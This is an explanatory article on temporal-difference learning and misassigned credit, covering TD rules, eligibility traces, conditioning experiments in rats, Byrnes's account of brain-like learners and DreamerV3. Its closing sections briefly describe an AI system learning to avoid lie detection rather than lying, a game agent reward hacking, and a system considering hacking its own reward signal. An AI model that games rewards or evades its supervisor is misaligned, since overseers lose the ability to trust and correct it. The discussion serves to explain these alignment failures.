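# Temporal-difference learning and misassigned credit: when a learner is wrong about what caused its reward

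## Reward, prediction and the credit assignment problem

Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) is a method for learning to predict how much reward lies ahead. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, using a signal that rates its results instead of being given the right answers. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use TD learning as a model of how animals learn. The computer scientist Richard Sutton worked out much of its theory in the 1980s. TD learning is one answer to an older problem, called the credit assignment problem, of deciding which of the things that came before a good outcome should gain value.

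Suppose a program that is learning a board game by playing it wins on its fortieth move. Some of the forty moves were good, many probably made no difference, and one or two may have been blunders that the opponent missed. The program has to decide which moves to repeat in the next game, with only the win as evidence. If it favours all forty equally, it learns the blunders too, and if it favours only the last, it learns how to finish off a won position but not how to reach one.

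### The parts of a learner

At each moment the program is in some state (the position on the board) and takes an action (a move). Reward is a number the program receives that measures how well things are going at that moment, such as 1 for the winning move and 0 for every other move. In an animal, an innate signal such as the taste of food serves as the reward. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can be as simple as a table with one move for each position, or it can be a large neural network, and some of its choices may be random.

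Value is the learner's estimate of the total reward to come from a state or an action. Reward and value easily come apart. A quiet position on move twelve pays nothing, yet it deserves a high value if wins tend to follow it. The total usually includes a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

total reward to come = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

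Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for winning on the eleventh move from now counts as about 0.35. With γ = 1, it counts in full, however far off it is.

Some learners also have a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that they use to predict and plan. A chess program, for example, can use the rules of the game to search several moves ahead before making one. Basic TD learning needs no world model. It learns directly from experience as it comes in, which is a large part of its appeal.

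The learner must also explore by trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. Otherwise, a program that overrates one opening will always play that opening and never collect the evidence against it. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* treats exploration and credit assignment as the field's two interdependent problems, since exploration discovers useful experience and credit assignment puts it to use.

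### Minsky's problem

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, posed the credit assignment problem, the question of how a machine should divide the credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) quotes his explanation of the difficulty. In chess or checkers the test of success is clear, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

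The simplest way to assign credit is to split it equally, so that if a million decisions went into a win, each gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this could work only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that machines of this kind would solve only easy problems. A program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write other programs illustrates the difficulty. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions more likely to appear again in the same places. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this to Friedberg's scheme crediting each instruction separately, when the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

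Minsky favoured breaking a task into subgoals and rewarding the machine as it reached each one. The same 1961 paper sketched a device, closely related to TD learning, that learns which signals have usually come before reward and then issues its own reward when they appear. Such a device might eventually let a machine do without its trainer, but Minsky saw a danger that the machine's values could drift until they no longer served any useful purpose.

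Credit assignment has a temporal form (which moment earned the reward?) and a structural form (what about that moment earned it?). Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026), in *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, imagine a cook who receives a compliment. From "The seasoning was perfect," the cook learns what to repeat. After "Great dinner!", the cook has to work out what made it good. The temporal question is whether the marinade from the night before or the last ten minutes in the oven made the difference. If it was the marinade, the structural question is whether the lemon or the salt deserves the credit. In a neural network, the structural question is which of the many internal parts to adjust. Pignatelli and colleagues leave the structural question out of their survey, along with the problem of dividing credit among several agents who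 act together. Like their survey, the basic TD rule deals with the temporal question.

### Correcting one guess by a later guess

The obvious way to learn values is to wait until the game ends, then move the estimate for every position the program passed through some of the way toward the result. This method is sound, but it is slow and uses a lot of memory, because no estimate changes until the game is over and the program must store all forty positions until then. Barto, Sutton and Watkins write in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that decisions with delayed consequences are very common but hard to handle with supervised learning, which pairs each situation with a known right answer.

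In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one. Sutton addressed the general problem in a doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), then separated the prediction method from the larger systems around it in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). In an example from the 1988 paper, a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, and puts the chance at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner has to wait until Saturday to judge Monday's figure, while a TD learner raises its prediction for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's figure, because the forecaster knows more by Tuesday.

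The update rule follows from the definition of value. The total reward to come from a state s is the next reward r plus the discounted total from the next state, s′. So if the learner's values were exactly right, then on average

V(s) = r + γV(s′)

A learner's estimates are not exactly right, and the two sides will differ. The right-hand side is usually the better estimate, because it contains a reward that the learner has actually received and a guess made one step nearer the end. So the learner moves the old estimate part of the way toward the new one:

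V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate V(s) moves. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the new state's value, minus the old estimate. If the outcome is better than the old estimate implied, the error is positive and V(s) rises. If it is worse, V(s) falls, and if the estimate was right, V(s) stays the same. Researchers call this version TD(0). It corrects only the estimate for the state the learner has just left. Other versions also correct the estimates for earlier states, using a fading record of those states called an eligibility trace.

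These small corrections add up to the large one. Suppose a program rates its chance of winning at 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.3, and then wins, which counts as 1. The first guess was too low by 0.5. The successive changes were +0.1, −0.3 and +0.7, which also sum to 0.5. Sutton used this identity to show that one TD method makes the same total changes as a standard method that waits for the outcome, but spreads the computation over the sequence.

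Correcting a guess with a later guess can be better than waiting for the real result, even when that result will come soon. Sutton illustrated this with a game in which a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. One day the player reaches a new position, moves from it into the bad one, and wins anyway. A learner that waits for the outcome concludes that the new position is a winning one, while a TD learner concludes that it is poor because it led to a poor position. The TD learner is probably right, since the win owed more to luck after the bad position than to anything before it.

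An experiment in the same paper supports this. A marker starts in the middle of a row of five squares and steps left or right at random until it falls off one end. The task is to estimate, for each square, the chance that the marker will leave on the right. Sutton prepared 100 training sets of ten walks each. When each method went over the same ten walks until its estimates settled, TD(0) came closest to the true chances and the method that waits for the outcome did worst. This was surprising because waiting for the outcome provably gives the smallest possible error on the walks already seen. But it does so by fitting chance patterns in those ten walks that do not recur in new ones. When the methods saw each walk only once, a method between these two did best, and waiting for the outcome was again the worst. Sutton also proved that for processes of this type, with a small enough learning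 rate, the average predictions of TD(0) converge to the correct ones.

### A cue, a wait and some food

In a small example of the rule, a light comes on (the cue), a pause follows (the wait), and then food arrives, with a reward of 1. Every value starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. On each trial the learner makes one update when the cue ends and the wait begins, and another when the wait ends and the food arrives. Nothing follows the food, so the value after it is 0.

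| Trial | TD error as the cue ends | Value of the cue | TD error as the food arrives | Value of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, the cue's value stays at 0 because the learner has received no reward when the cue ends, and the wait that follows also has a value of 0. When the food arrives, the error is 1, and the value of the wait rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the cue is followed by a wait worth 0.5, so the cue's value rises to 0.25 before any food appears on that trial. On the third trial, the wait is worth 0.75 when the cue ends, so the error is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the cue's value rises by half of that, to 0.5.

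Value moves backward in time in the sense that each state takes its value from the state after it. The wait must gain value from the food before the cue can gain any from the wait. As the food becomes predictable, the prediction error at the food shrinks and an error appears earlier in the sequence. Neuroscientists have found a similar shift in the firing of dopamine cells. With more trials, both values approach 1, and by the tenth trial the wait is at 0.999 and the cue at 0.989. With γ = 0.9 instead, the cue would settle at 0.9, because the food is one step further from the cue than from the wait.

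A learner that waited for the outcome would have done better here, because its values for the cue and the wait would both have risen from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. Nothing in this example is random, so TD learning has no chance variation to filter out and is simply slower. In the forty-move game, if the program played the same moves every time, the win would not affect the opening position's value until the fortieth game. Sutton pointed out that a learner can avoid this delay by working backward through a finished sequence, but it then has to store the sequence and can no longer learn as it goes.

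### The Markov assumption

TD learning uses the value of the next state in place of all the rewards that come after it. This is safe only if the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) set out this condition, called the Markov property, in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. When it holds, a learner that knows the current state needs no record of the past. A checkers position comes close to meeting the condition, because how the pieces reached their squares has little effect on the rest of the game, but a poker player's current hand does not, because an opponent's earlier bets are evidence about the cards that opponent holds.

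When the assumption fails, the learner can assign the wrong values. Suppose the light in the example is blue half the time and red the other half. Food always follows blue and never follows red, but the wait looks the same in both cases. The learner therefore has a single value for the wait, which settles near 0.5 with a small learning rate because food follows half of all waits. Both lights take their value from the wait, so they also end up near 0.5. A learner that compared each light's value with the final outcome would learn the correct values, 1 for blue and 0 for red.

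Sutton recognised the weakness and illustrated it with a version of the board-game example. If the bad position usually leads to a loss but always leads to a win when the new position comes before it, TD learning may well do worse than waiting for the result. Sutton judged that the order of events would help a learner more often than it misled one. That seems fair for many games, but less so for a robot or an animal that perceives only part of its surroundings, because different states will often look alike to it.

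### Order without cause

A learner can also be wrong about what produced its reward even when its state leaves nothing out. The values in the table above are the same whether the light switches on the feeder or a clock operates both, because the rule uses only the order of events and the size of the reward. If the light does not operate the feeder, its value is still a good forecast of food, but it could be useless for deciding how to get food, because switching on the light would not produce any.

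Arumugam and Griffiths, in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, compare the logic of TD learning and eligibility traces to the fallacy *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, "after it, therefore because of it". They cite a test in which an agent sees a weather forecast and chooses whether to take an umbrella, then makes a long series of decisions that have no effect. If it rains at the end, the agent gains or loses reward depending on whether it took the umbrella. They expect standard TD methods to have more trouble connecting the reward with the umbrella as the series gets longer. Maulhardt and colleagues also warn that a learner that relies only on the order of events may credit those that happened to fall between the cause and the reward.

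In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) still describe a form of TD learning as the most common approach to credit assignment, though they suspect that closeness in time is too simple a guide in complex environments. There is also no settled standard for judging the method. Pignatelli and colleagues found no agreement on how to define credit mathematically, beyond some measure of an action's influence on an outcome. TD learning does not measure that influence directly. It needs only one event to precede another, which raises the question of what happens when the earlier event was not the cause.

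## How a temporal-difference update gives value to concepts

A table of values has one entry for each state, so it helps only when states recur, and few do outside small problems. No student sits exactly the same exam twice, and a checkers program will never see most positions. A learner therefore needs to apply what it learned in one situation to others that resemble it. Learners usually do this by describing each situation in terms of features it shares with others and attaching value to those features. A feature that the learner has formed itself, as part of its world model, is a concept, such as "my exam" or "my striped socks".

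Learning about concepts can be much faster than learning about whole states. But several concepts are usually active when a reward arrives, so the learner has to divide the credit among them, a structural question that the basic TD rule doesn't address.

### From a table to a sum

The simplest method gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of the active concepts:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … = Σ wᵢxᵢ

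Here wᵢ is the weight of concept i, and xᵢ is how active that concept is, from 0 (inactive) to 1 (fully active). Researchers call this linear TD learning, because value is a weighted sum. The table is the special case in which each state has its own concept and exactly one concept is active at a time.

The TD error keeps its earlier form. If V′ is the value of the concepts active at the next moment, then

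δ = r + γV′ − V

and the learner corrects every weight by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αδxᵢ

The update includes xᵢ because raising wᵢ by a small amount raises V by xᵢ times that amount. To move V toward its target, r + γV′, while changing the weights as little as possible, the learner should change each weight in proportion to its xᵢ. An inactive concept contributed nothing to the estimate, so its weight does not change. The weight of every fully active concept changes by the same amount, αδ.

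An xᵢ of 1 means only that the concept was active, not that it affected the reward. If ten concepts are active when a reward arrives and one of them produced it, all ten gain equally. Because the gains add up, a single update with α = 0.25 and four active concepts closes the whole gap between V and a final reward. With more than eight, each update overshoots by more than the gap itself, and the estimates grow without limit. Learners with many active concepts therefore need a small learning rate.

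### The lucky socks

Suppose a student prepares for an exam, wears striped socks to it, and passes, for a reward of 1. Only the preparation helped. The concepts of preparation and striped socks are both active when the result arrives, both weights start at 0, and α is 0.25. Nothing follows the result, so V′ is 0. The student then does the same for two more exams.

| Exam | Value before the result | TD error | Weight of preparation | Weight of the socks |
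|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

With more exams, both weights approach 0.5 and their sum approaches 1. The forecast is then correct whenever the student both prepares and wears the socks, but half of the value is still credit misassigned to the socks.

The mistake shows only when one concept is present without the other. Suppose both weights have reached 0.5, and the student wears the socks to an exam without preparing, and fails. The value before the result is 0.5, the reward is 0, and the error is −0.5. The socks are the only active concept, so only their weight changes, falling to 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375. Preparation stays at 0.5. On the next prepared day in the socks, the forecast is only 0.875, and a pass raises both weights by about 0.03. If prepared passes and unprepared failures keep alternating,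 always in the socks, then after ten more of each the weight is about 0.10 for the socks and 0.82 for preparation. The rule can correct its own mistake, but it needs quite a lot of exams that separate the two concepts.

The order of events matters too. If the student first wears the socks to easy quizzes that anyone would pass, the socks alone can reach a weight of 1. Now the student prepares for a hard exam for the first time, wears the socks, and passes. The forecast was already 1, so the error is 0 and preparation gains no weight, however often the student repeats this. Preparation can gain weight only if an outcome differs from the forecast, such as when the student fails in the socks or passes without them.

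### Concepts that always occur together

As long as preparation and the socks always occur together, every update changes their weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays constant. The learner can end at any pair of weights that adds up to 1, and the starting weights determine which pair it reaches. If the socks' weight starts 0.6 higher, the final weights are 0.8 for the socks and 0.2 for preparation. If the weights start equal, both end at 0.5.

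Proofs that linear TD learning converges commonly excluded this case by assuming that no feature is redundant, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024) drops the assumption as unrealistic, since there is usually no way to guarantee it for features that a neural network has learned. It proves that the method still converges and that all the possible end points give the same estimates of value. The end point that learning tends toward depends on the initial weights. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) establishes how fast learning approaches this set of solutions. These results are reassuring for someone who wants only a forecast, but less so for credit, because two learners with identical experience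 and equally good forecasts can divide the value differently between the socks and the preparation.

Rats also seem to divide credit between cues that occur together. In *Intraperitoneal 8-OH-DPAT reduces competition from contextual but not discrete conditioning cues*, some rats received a light before a shock, and others received the light and a noise together before the shock. When later tested alone, the light frightened the second group less. The difference was clear after two training sessions but not after one. That roughly fits the rule, because early in training neither group expects the shock, so the errors are about the same size and the light gains about as much with the noise as without it.

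### Eligibility traces

The student in the example put on the socks and did the preparation well before the result. If a concept is no longer active when the reward arrives, its xᵢ is 0 and the simple update passes it by. The value can still reach it, but only step by step over repeated trials, as it did for the light in the earlier example of a cue, a wait and some food. An eligibility trace shortens the process. Each concept gets a second number, eᵢ, which rises when the concept is active and then fades:

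eᵢ ← γλeᵢ + xᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αδeᵢ

The new parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades, and the method is called TD(λ). With λ = 0, the trace is just xᵢ and the rule is TD(0) again. With λ = 1, the trace fades only through the discount factor, and the updates are close to those of a method that waits for the final outcome. Values between 0 and 1 give intermediate methods, like those in Sutton's random-walk experiment.

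In the example with the light, γ was 1 and α was 0.5. If λ is 0.5, the light's trace has faded from 1 to 0.5 by the time the food arrives. The light therefore gains 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the first trial, whereas it gained nothing under TD(0).

Traces get credit to earlier events sooner, but they don't help the learner identify causes. Suppose the student studies in the morning, takes a bus, then sits the exam, and wears the socks throughout. With γλ = 0.9, the trace for studying decays from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, while the trace for the socks grows from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 because they are present at every step. When the first reward arrives, the socks therefore gain more than three times as much value as the studying. Some versions cap the trace at 1, which narrows the gap (1 against 0.81), but the socks still gain more.

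Animals also give a cue less credit when there is a gap between it and the outcome. *The serial blocking effect* reports an experiment in which one group of rats got a shock as soon as a light went off and another group got it 30 seconds later. The rats with no gap froze more at the light and learned to do so faster. A fading trace would produce this pattern, but so would other mechanisms, including the step-by-step kind.

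### Byrnes's account of a brain-like learner

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn the way brains do, uses a related rule to explain how such a learner comes to want things. His account appears in a series of essays that he revised in 2026. He presents most of it as his current view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

In this account, a "thought" is everything active in the world model at one moment, including what a person is seeing, remembering and planning. Learned predictors take the active concepts as input. One estimates how good the thought is, and others estimate things like whether the person is about to taste something sweet or to cry. Their outputs go to innate circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which either accept the estimate of value or override it with their own signal. The thought persists and can drive action if its final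 value is good, and is replaced by another thought if it is bad.

In one of Byrnes's examples, a person feels cold and thinks of a sweater upstairs. Nothing pleasant happens during the thirty seconds on the stairs, but the person keeps climbing because a learned predictor assigns a high value to the thought of putting on the sweater, and the innate circuits use that estimate. Once the sweater is on, the circuits detect warmth and override the estimate with their own value. Any difference between the two values changes the predictor's weights on the active concepts. If the thought changes before an override, the predictor's new estimate serves as the target for the old one, which is TD learning.

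A learner can therefore have preferences only about concepts it has. People cannot like something they have never conceived of, even if they would enjoy it once they encountered it. Knowing about a reward also does not have the same effect as getting it. Byrnes has never taken cocaine and reports that the idea leaves him roughly indifferent, although he is sure the drug would produce intense feelings. His world model contains that fact, but the fact has not changed his value estimates. He later bases an argument about unintended goals on this gap.

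Concepts also help with TD learning's slowness over long delays. If value had to move back a fraction of a second at a time, a person would need roughly ten million vacations before planning one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that some concepts stay active through the delay. "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite. The bite raises that concept's weight, so the next bus ride has a higher value straight away. Under the linear rule, a single concept active through both the cue and the wait in the food example would have a weight of 0.5 after one trial, and the cue would start the second trial with a value of 0.5 instead of 0.

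Byrnes thinks the brain's value estimate is closer to a forecast of the next override than to the textbook sum of all future rewards. His evidence is partly introspective, in that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. The idea is among the more speculative parts of the account, but it does not affect the exam example, which has only one reward.

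Byrnes's first approximation is that the credit goes to whatever thought is active when the error arrives. The person doesn't choose where the credit goes, but can influence it by choosing what to think about. A prize-winner's brain may credit hard work or lucky underwear. Byrnes qualifies this approximation in four ways, some much better supported than others.

### What "active now" means

Which concepts an update affects depends on its exact timing. In Byrnes's example, someone is walking down the street thinking about last night's television show when a stranger punches them in the back. Almost at once, the person's attention jumps to the pain and its source, and the predictors update. If the update came before the shift in attention, the person would expect a sore back whenever they thought about the show. Byrnes believes that the brain mostly shifts attention first, with perhaps a slight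 false association left over.

A related problem arises when a student doing algebra outdoors thinks of taking the square root of both sides, and a fifth of a second later a phone alarm goes off for an appointment. An ordinary TD update would move the value of the square-root idea toward the value of the appointment, even though the two are unrelated. Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly switches off this kind of learning when something seizes attention, which textbook TD learning does not do. He offers this example and the punch as thought experiments to illustrate what a sensible brain would need to do.

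### Taste, light and noise

Learners can also have built-in tendencies to credit some kinds of concept and not others. The basic finding, reported in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966), is well established. Garcia and Koelling let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off lights and noise when they licked it. They then made some of the rats ill and shocked the feet of others. Later they tested the sweet taste and the lights and noise separately. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the lights and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. All of the rats had met both cues together, so a rule that gave equal credit to everything active would not have predicted this difference.

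Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers objecting that it had too many treatments and others that it had too few. His group repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as cues, and the animals again learned to associate shock with size and illness with taste.

Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the original experiment had no control groups, so the illness might have made rats wary of tastes in general, and the shock might have made them wary of lights and noises. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but fade within hours. They then designed an experiment in which neither could explain the result. Each rat had one conditioning trial with one cue, either a light or a sweet taste. Some rats received the shock that day and the illness the next, and others received them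 in the reverse order, so all had experienced both before the test several days later. The rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock and a taste that had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned to associate the light with illness or the taste with shock.

Byrnes's explanation is that the predictor for nausea receives signals about taste but not about sights and sounds, while the predictor for freezing in fear receives signals about sights and sounds but not about taste. In the linear rule, this means leaving some of the xᵢ out of a predictor's sum. The mechanism is plausible, but the behaviour alone cannot confirm it. The separation is also probably incomplete, since Domjan notes that rats can learn to avoid a taste that precedes shock under quite different conditions. A lower learning rate for some pairs of cue and outcome would fit that finding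 better than a missing connection.

Such a tendency prevents misassigned credit when it matches how the world works, as it does for a rat whose illnesses mostly come from food. It would cause mistakes in a place where a sound signaled bad water.

### Credit after several hours

Taste aversion is also an exception to the usual rule about timing, because a rat that falls ill can develop an aversion to something it tasted hours earlier. Domjan describes this as thoroughly established at delays of four to six hours and says no one has found learning over such delays in other situations.

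An eligibility trace can describe the effect only if it decays unusually slowly. To keep half its strength after four hours, a trace could lose no more than about 0.005% each second. If every concept had a trace like that, an illness at noon would lower the value of nearly everything that had happened since breakfast. Restricting the long trace to tastes avoids this. Byrnes amends his first approximation to say that credit goes to whichever neurons are in a specially marked state, and proposes that taste neurons stay marked for several hours after they fire. Bad food takes roughly a few hours to make an animal ill, so the trace may have evolved to last about that long.

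### Blocking

Byrnes's last qualification is that credit assignment works by "finders keepers". Once a learner can predict an outcome, the error disappears, and no other concept gains value from that outcome, even one that would have predicted it just as well. The lucky socks with a weight of 1 are an example. Byrnes thinks this is related to blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin studied in rats.

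In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) studied hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. Occasionally a noise, a light, or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. A rat that expected the shock stopped pressing. Kamin measured this by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and a ratio of 0 means the rat stopped altogether. After training, he tested the light alone.

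| Training, with the number of trials | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together (8) | 0.05 |
| Noise (16), then noise and light together (8) | 0.45 |
| Noise (24), no light before the test | 0.44 |
| Noise and light together (8), then noise (16) | 0.25 |

Eight trials with the noise and light together were enough to make rats fear the light, unless they had already learned about the noise. In that case, the light had no more effect than it did on rats that had never seen it. The rats in the last row had the same number of each kind of trial as the blocked rats, but in the opposite order. They feared the light, though less than the rats in the first row did. Kamin attributed this difference to the four extra days before their test.

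The linear rule gives the same pattern. It works for an unpleasant outcome as well as a reward, because it can predict any quantity. If the noise already predicts the shock fully, δ is 0 when the light is added, and the light's weight stays at 0. If trials with both the noise and the light come first, the two share the credit, and later trials with the noise alone don't change the light's weight, because the light is inactive. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an error-correcting model of conditioning that handles blocking in the same way. With a single step and no later value to predict, linear TD learning is the same as their model.

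Several of Kamin's variations also fit. When he stopped the noise training early, the block was only partial. When he taught the rats that the noise had become harmless before he added the light, there was no block. When he did this after the trials with the noise and light together, the block remained. Raising the shock from 1 milliampere to 4 when the light first appeared nearly removed the block, bringing the ratio for the light down to 0.14. A shock of 4 milliamperes throughout did not have this effect (0.36). The rats learned about the light because the shock was stronger than the noise had led them to expect.

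Kamin's results showed that the rats noticed the light, although he had first thought they were too occupied with the noise. When he first added the light to the noise, 106 of 153 rats suppressed their pressing less than they had just before, and only 17 suppressed it more. If he left out the shock when the light was on, rats began to distinguish the combination from the noise alone after a single trial. He concluded that an animal learns about a signal only when the outcome surprises it.

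A more sensitive test showed that blocked rats had learned a little about the light, all of it on the first trial with the two signals together. Under the simplest linear rule, a fully trained rat should have learned nothing on that trial, because a new cue with a weight of 0 leaves the forecast unchanged. Kamin proposed that the unfamiliar light made the shock slightly surprising again.

Researchers also dispute how reliable blocking is. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) responds to Maes and colleagues, who reported 15 failures to reproduce it. He argues that their procedures differed from Kamin's in ways that matter, including how noticeable the signals were and how independent they were of each other. Maes and colleagues maintain that the failures are meaningful and that researchers need to establish when blocking occurs. That seems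 reasonable, since Kamin himself found that his results depended on how strong the signals were. When he paired the light with a much quieter noise from the start, the light took nearly all the credit, with a ratio of 0.03 against 0.42 for the noise. Animals learn from errors in a shared forecast, but the equal shares in the exam example are a simplification.

### Value over learned states in DreamerV3

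Engineers have built systems with a similar structure. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced one such system, the reinforcement learning program DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain a sequence of 12 items in a game of up to 36,000 steps.

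DreamerV3 trains three neural networks at the same time: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model compresses each image, along with a summary of what came before, into a set of numbers called a latent state. It learns to reconstruct the image from these numbers and to predict the next latent state and the reward. The critic estimates value from the latent state, and the actor, which is the policy, chooses actions. The critic and actor learn mainly from imagined sequences of 16 steps, in which the world model predicts what would follow from the actor's choices.

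The critic's target combines predicted rewards with its own later estimates. In slightly simplified form, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the target at each step is

G = r + γ[(1 − λ)V′ + λG′]

where V′ is the critic's estimate for the next latent state and G′ is the target for that state. With λ = 0 this is the familiar r + γV′. DreamerV3 uses λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.997, so most of the target comes from predicted rewards and estimates further along the sequence. The critic's own estimate stands in for everything beyond the sixteenth step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple version of the training objective for this family of programs, which is to reduce the squared gap between V and G. DreamerV3 itself predicts a whole range of possible returns and takes the average as its value.

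A neural network has no single weight for each concept, so in place of xᵢ its update uses the rate at which V changes with each adjustable parameter. For a weighted sum, that rate is xᵢ, which makes the linear rule the simplest case of the same method. As in the linear case, the correction affects whatever in the latent state contributes to the estimate, whether or not it produced the reward. This is harder to see in a network because the parts of a latent state have no labels like "socks" and "preparation".

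In an experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either image reconstruction or the prediction of reward and value from shaping DreamerV3's latent state. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so DreamerV3 learns its internal features largely by predicting what it will see, and it attaches value to those features. Byrnes's account divides learning in the same way. However, DreamerV3 uses its value estimates only to train the actor, which then acts without looking ahead, while in Byrnes's account value estimates help to judge each thought as it occurs.

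Such a learner may be able to correct misassigned credit through imagination. If the world model correctly predicts that socks have no effect on exams, it can generate days with preparation and no socks, and the critic can learn from those. But the world model learns about reward from experience too. If it has seen only days with both preparation and socks, it has no basis for predicting what happens when one is missing, and the critic will learn from whatever it predicts. DreamerV3 can test such cases by acting in its environment. Its successor, Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learned to obtain diamonds entirely from recorded data, so the recordings had to contain the cases that distinguish the possible causes.

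## Predicting reward and causing it

In the exam example, the student's forecasts became accurate while half of the value was still assigned to the socks. Such values are good enough for predicting results, but not for deciding how to get them.

### What makes credit wrong

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines credit assignment as "understanding the causal relationship between actions and rewards". On this view, an action deserves credit only if the reward would have been different, or less likely, without it. Under the criteria in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), an action should get credit if and only if it caused the outcome. The amount should depend on how much the action changed the outcome, compared with what the agent would normally have done.

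So a learner can credit something that didn't cause the reward, as it did with the socks, and can fail to credit something that did, as it did with preparation when the socks already predicted a pass.

Misassigned credit can come about in at least four ways.

**Coincidence.** Suppose a lamp lights at random, and food arrives on half of all trials whether the lamp is lit or not. There is a 1 in 8 chance that food arrives on all of the first three lit trials. If it does, a learner with α = 0.5 will value the lit lamp at 0.875, when the correct forecast is 0.5. This prediction is false, and more trials will tend to bring it back toward 0.5.

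A learner can correctly predict reward from something that does not cause it. More trials don't help, because the prediction has no error to correct. Schulte and Poupart (2024) give the example of doctor visits in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. People who visit the doctor are more likely to be ill, but staying away does not make anyone healthier.

In an example from *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026), Tessa punches someone in the stomach. The victim knows that a person threw the punch but mistakes Tessa for her identical twin, Jessa, and so becomes nervous around Jessa instead of Tessa. Under the linear rule, the whole correction went to the concept "Jessa" because it was active when the pain arrived and "Tessa" was not.

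Byrnes points out that many different value functions can agree with the same history of rewards. A value function that fits every past reward can therefore still fail in a new situation. Suppose a supervisor detects and penalises every lie an AI system tells during training. "Lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad" fit the penalties equally well. They differ only when the system considers a lie that nobody could detect, and by then it may have learned either one.

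These categories overlap. For example, switching on a lamp by hand for the first time is also a new situation. Byrnes treats ambiguity in the rewards as one reason credit assignment fails, and a missing concept as another. A learner with no concept for the real cause has to credit something else.

### When the reward itself is wrong

These mistakes can all happen without a fault in the reward. Reward misspecification is a different problem, in which the reward signal does not measure what its designer wanted. Byrnes mentions a program that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to follow the course, but it learned to collect points by going round in circles while on fire. The program was right about what earned points, so the fault was in what the designers had chosen to reward.

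Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and the designer's intention. Misassigned credit is a mismatch between the learner's values and what actually produces the reward. Byrnes calls the first a failure of "outer alignment" and the second a failure of "inner alignment". A system can have both problems at once.

Correct credit is therefore not always what the designer wants. If a supervisor penalises only the lies it detects, a system that learns to avoid detection has correctly learned what causes the penalties. A system that came to dislike lying itself would wrongly expect a penalty for an undetectable lie, but it would be closer to what the supervisor intended. Byrnes similarly argues that if a system considers hacking into its own reward signal, an update that raises the value it assigns to this plan might make its predictions more accurate but would still be bad.

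### Seeing and doing

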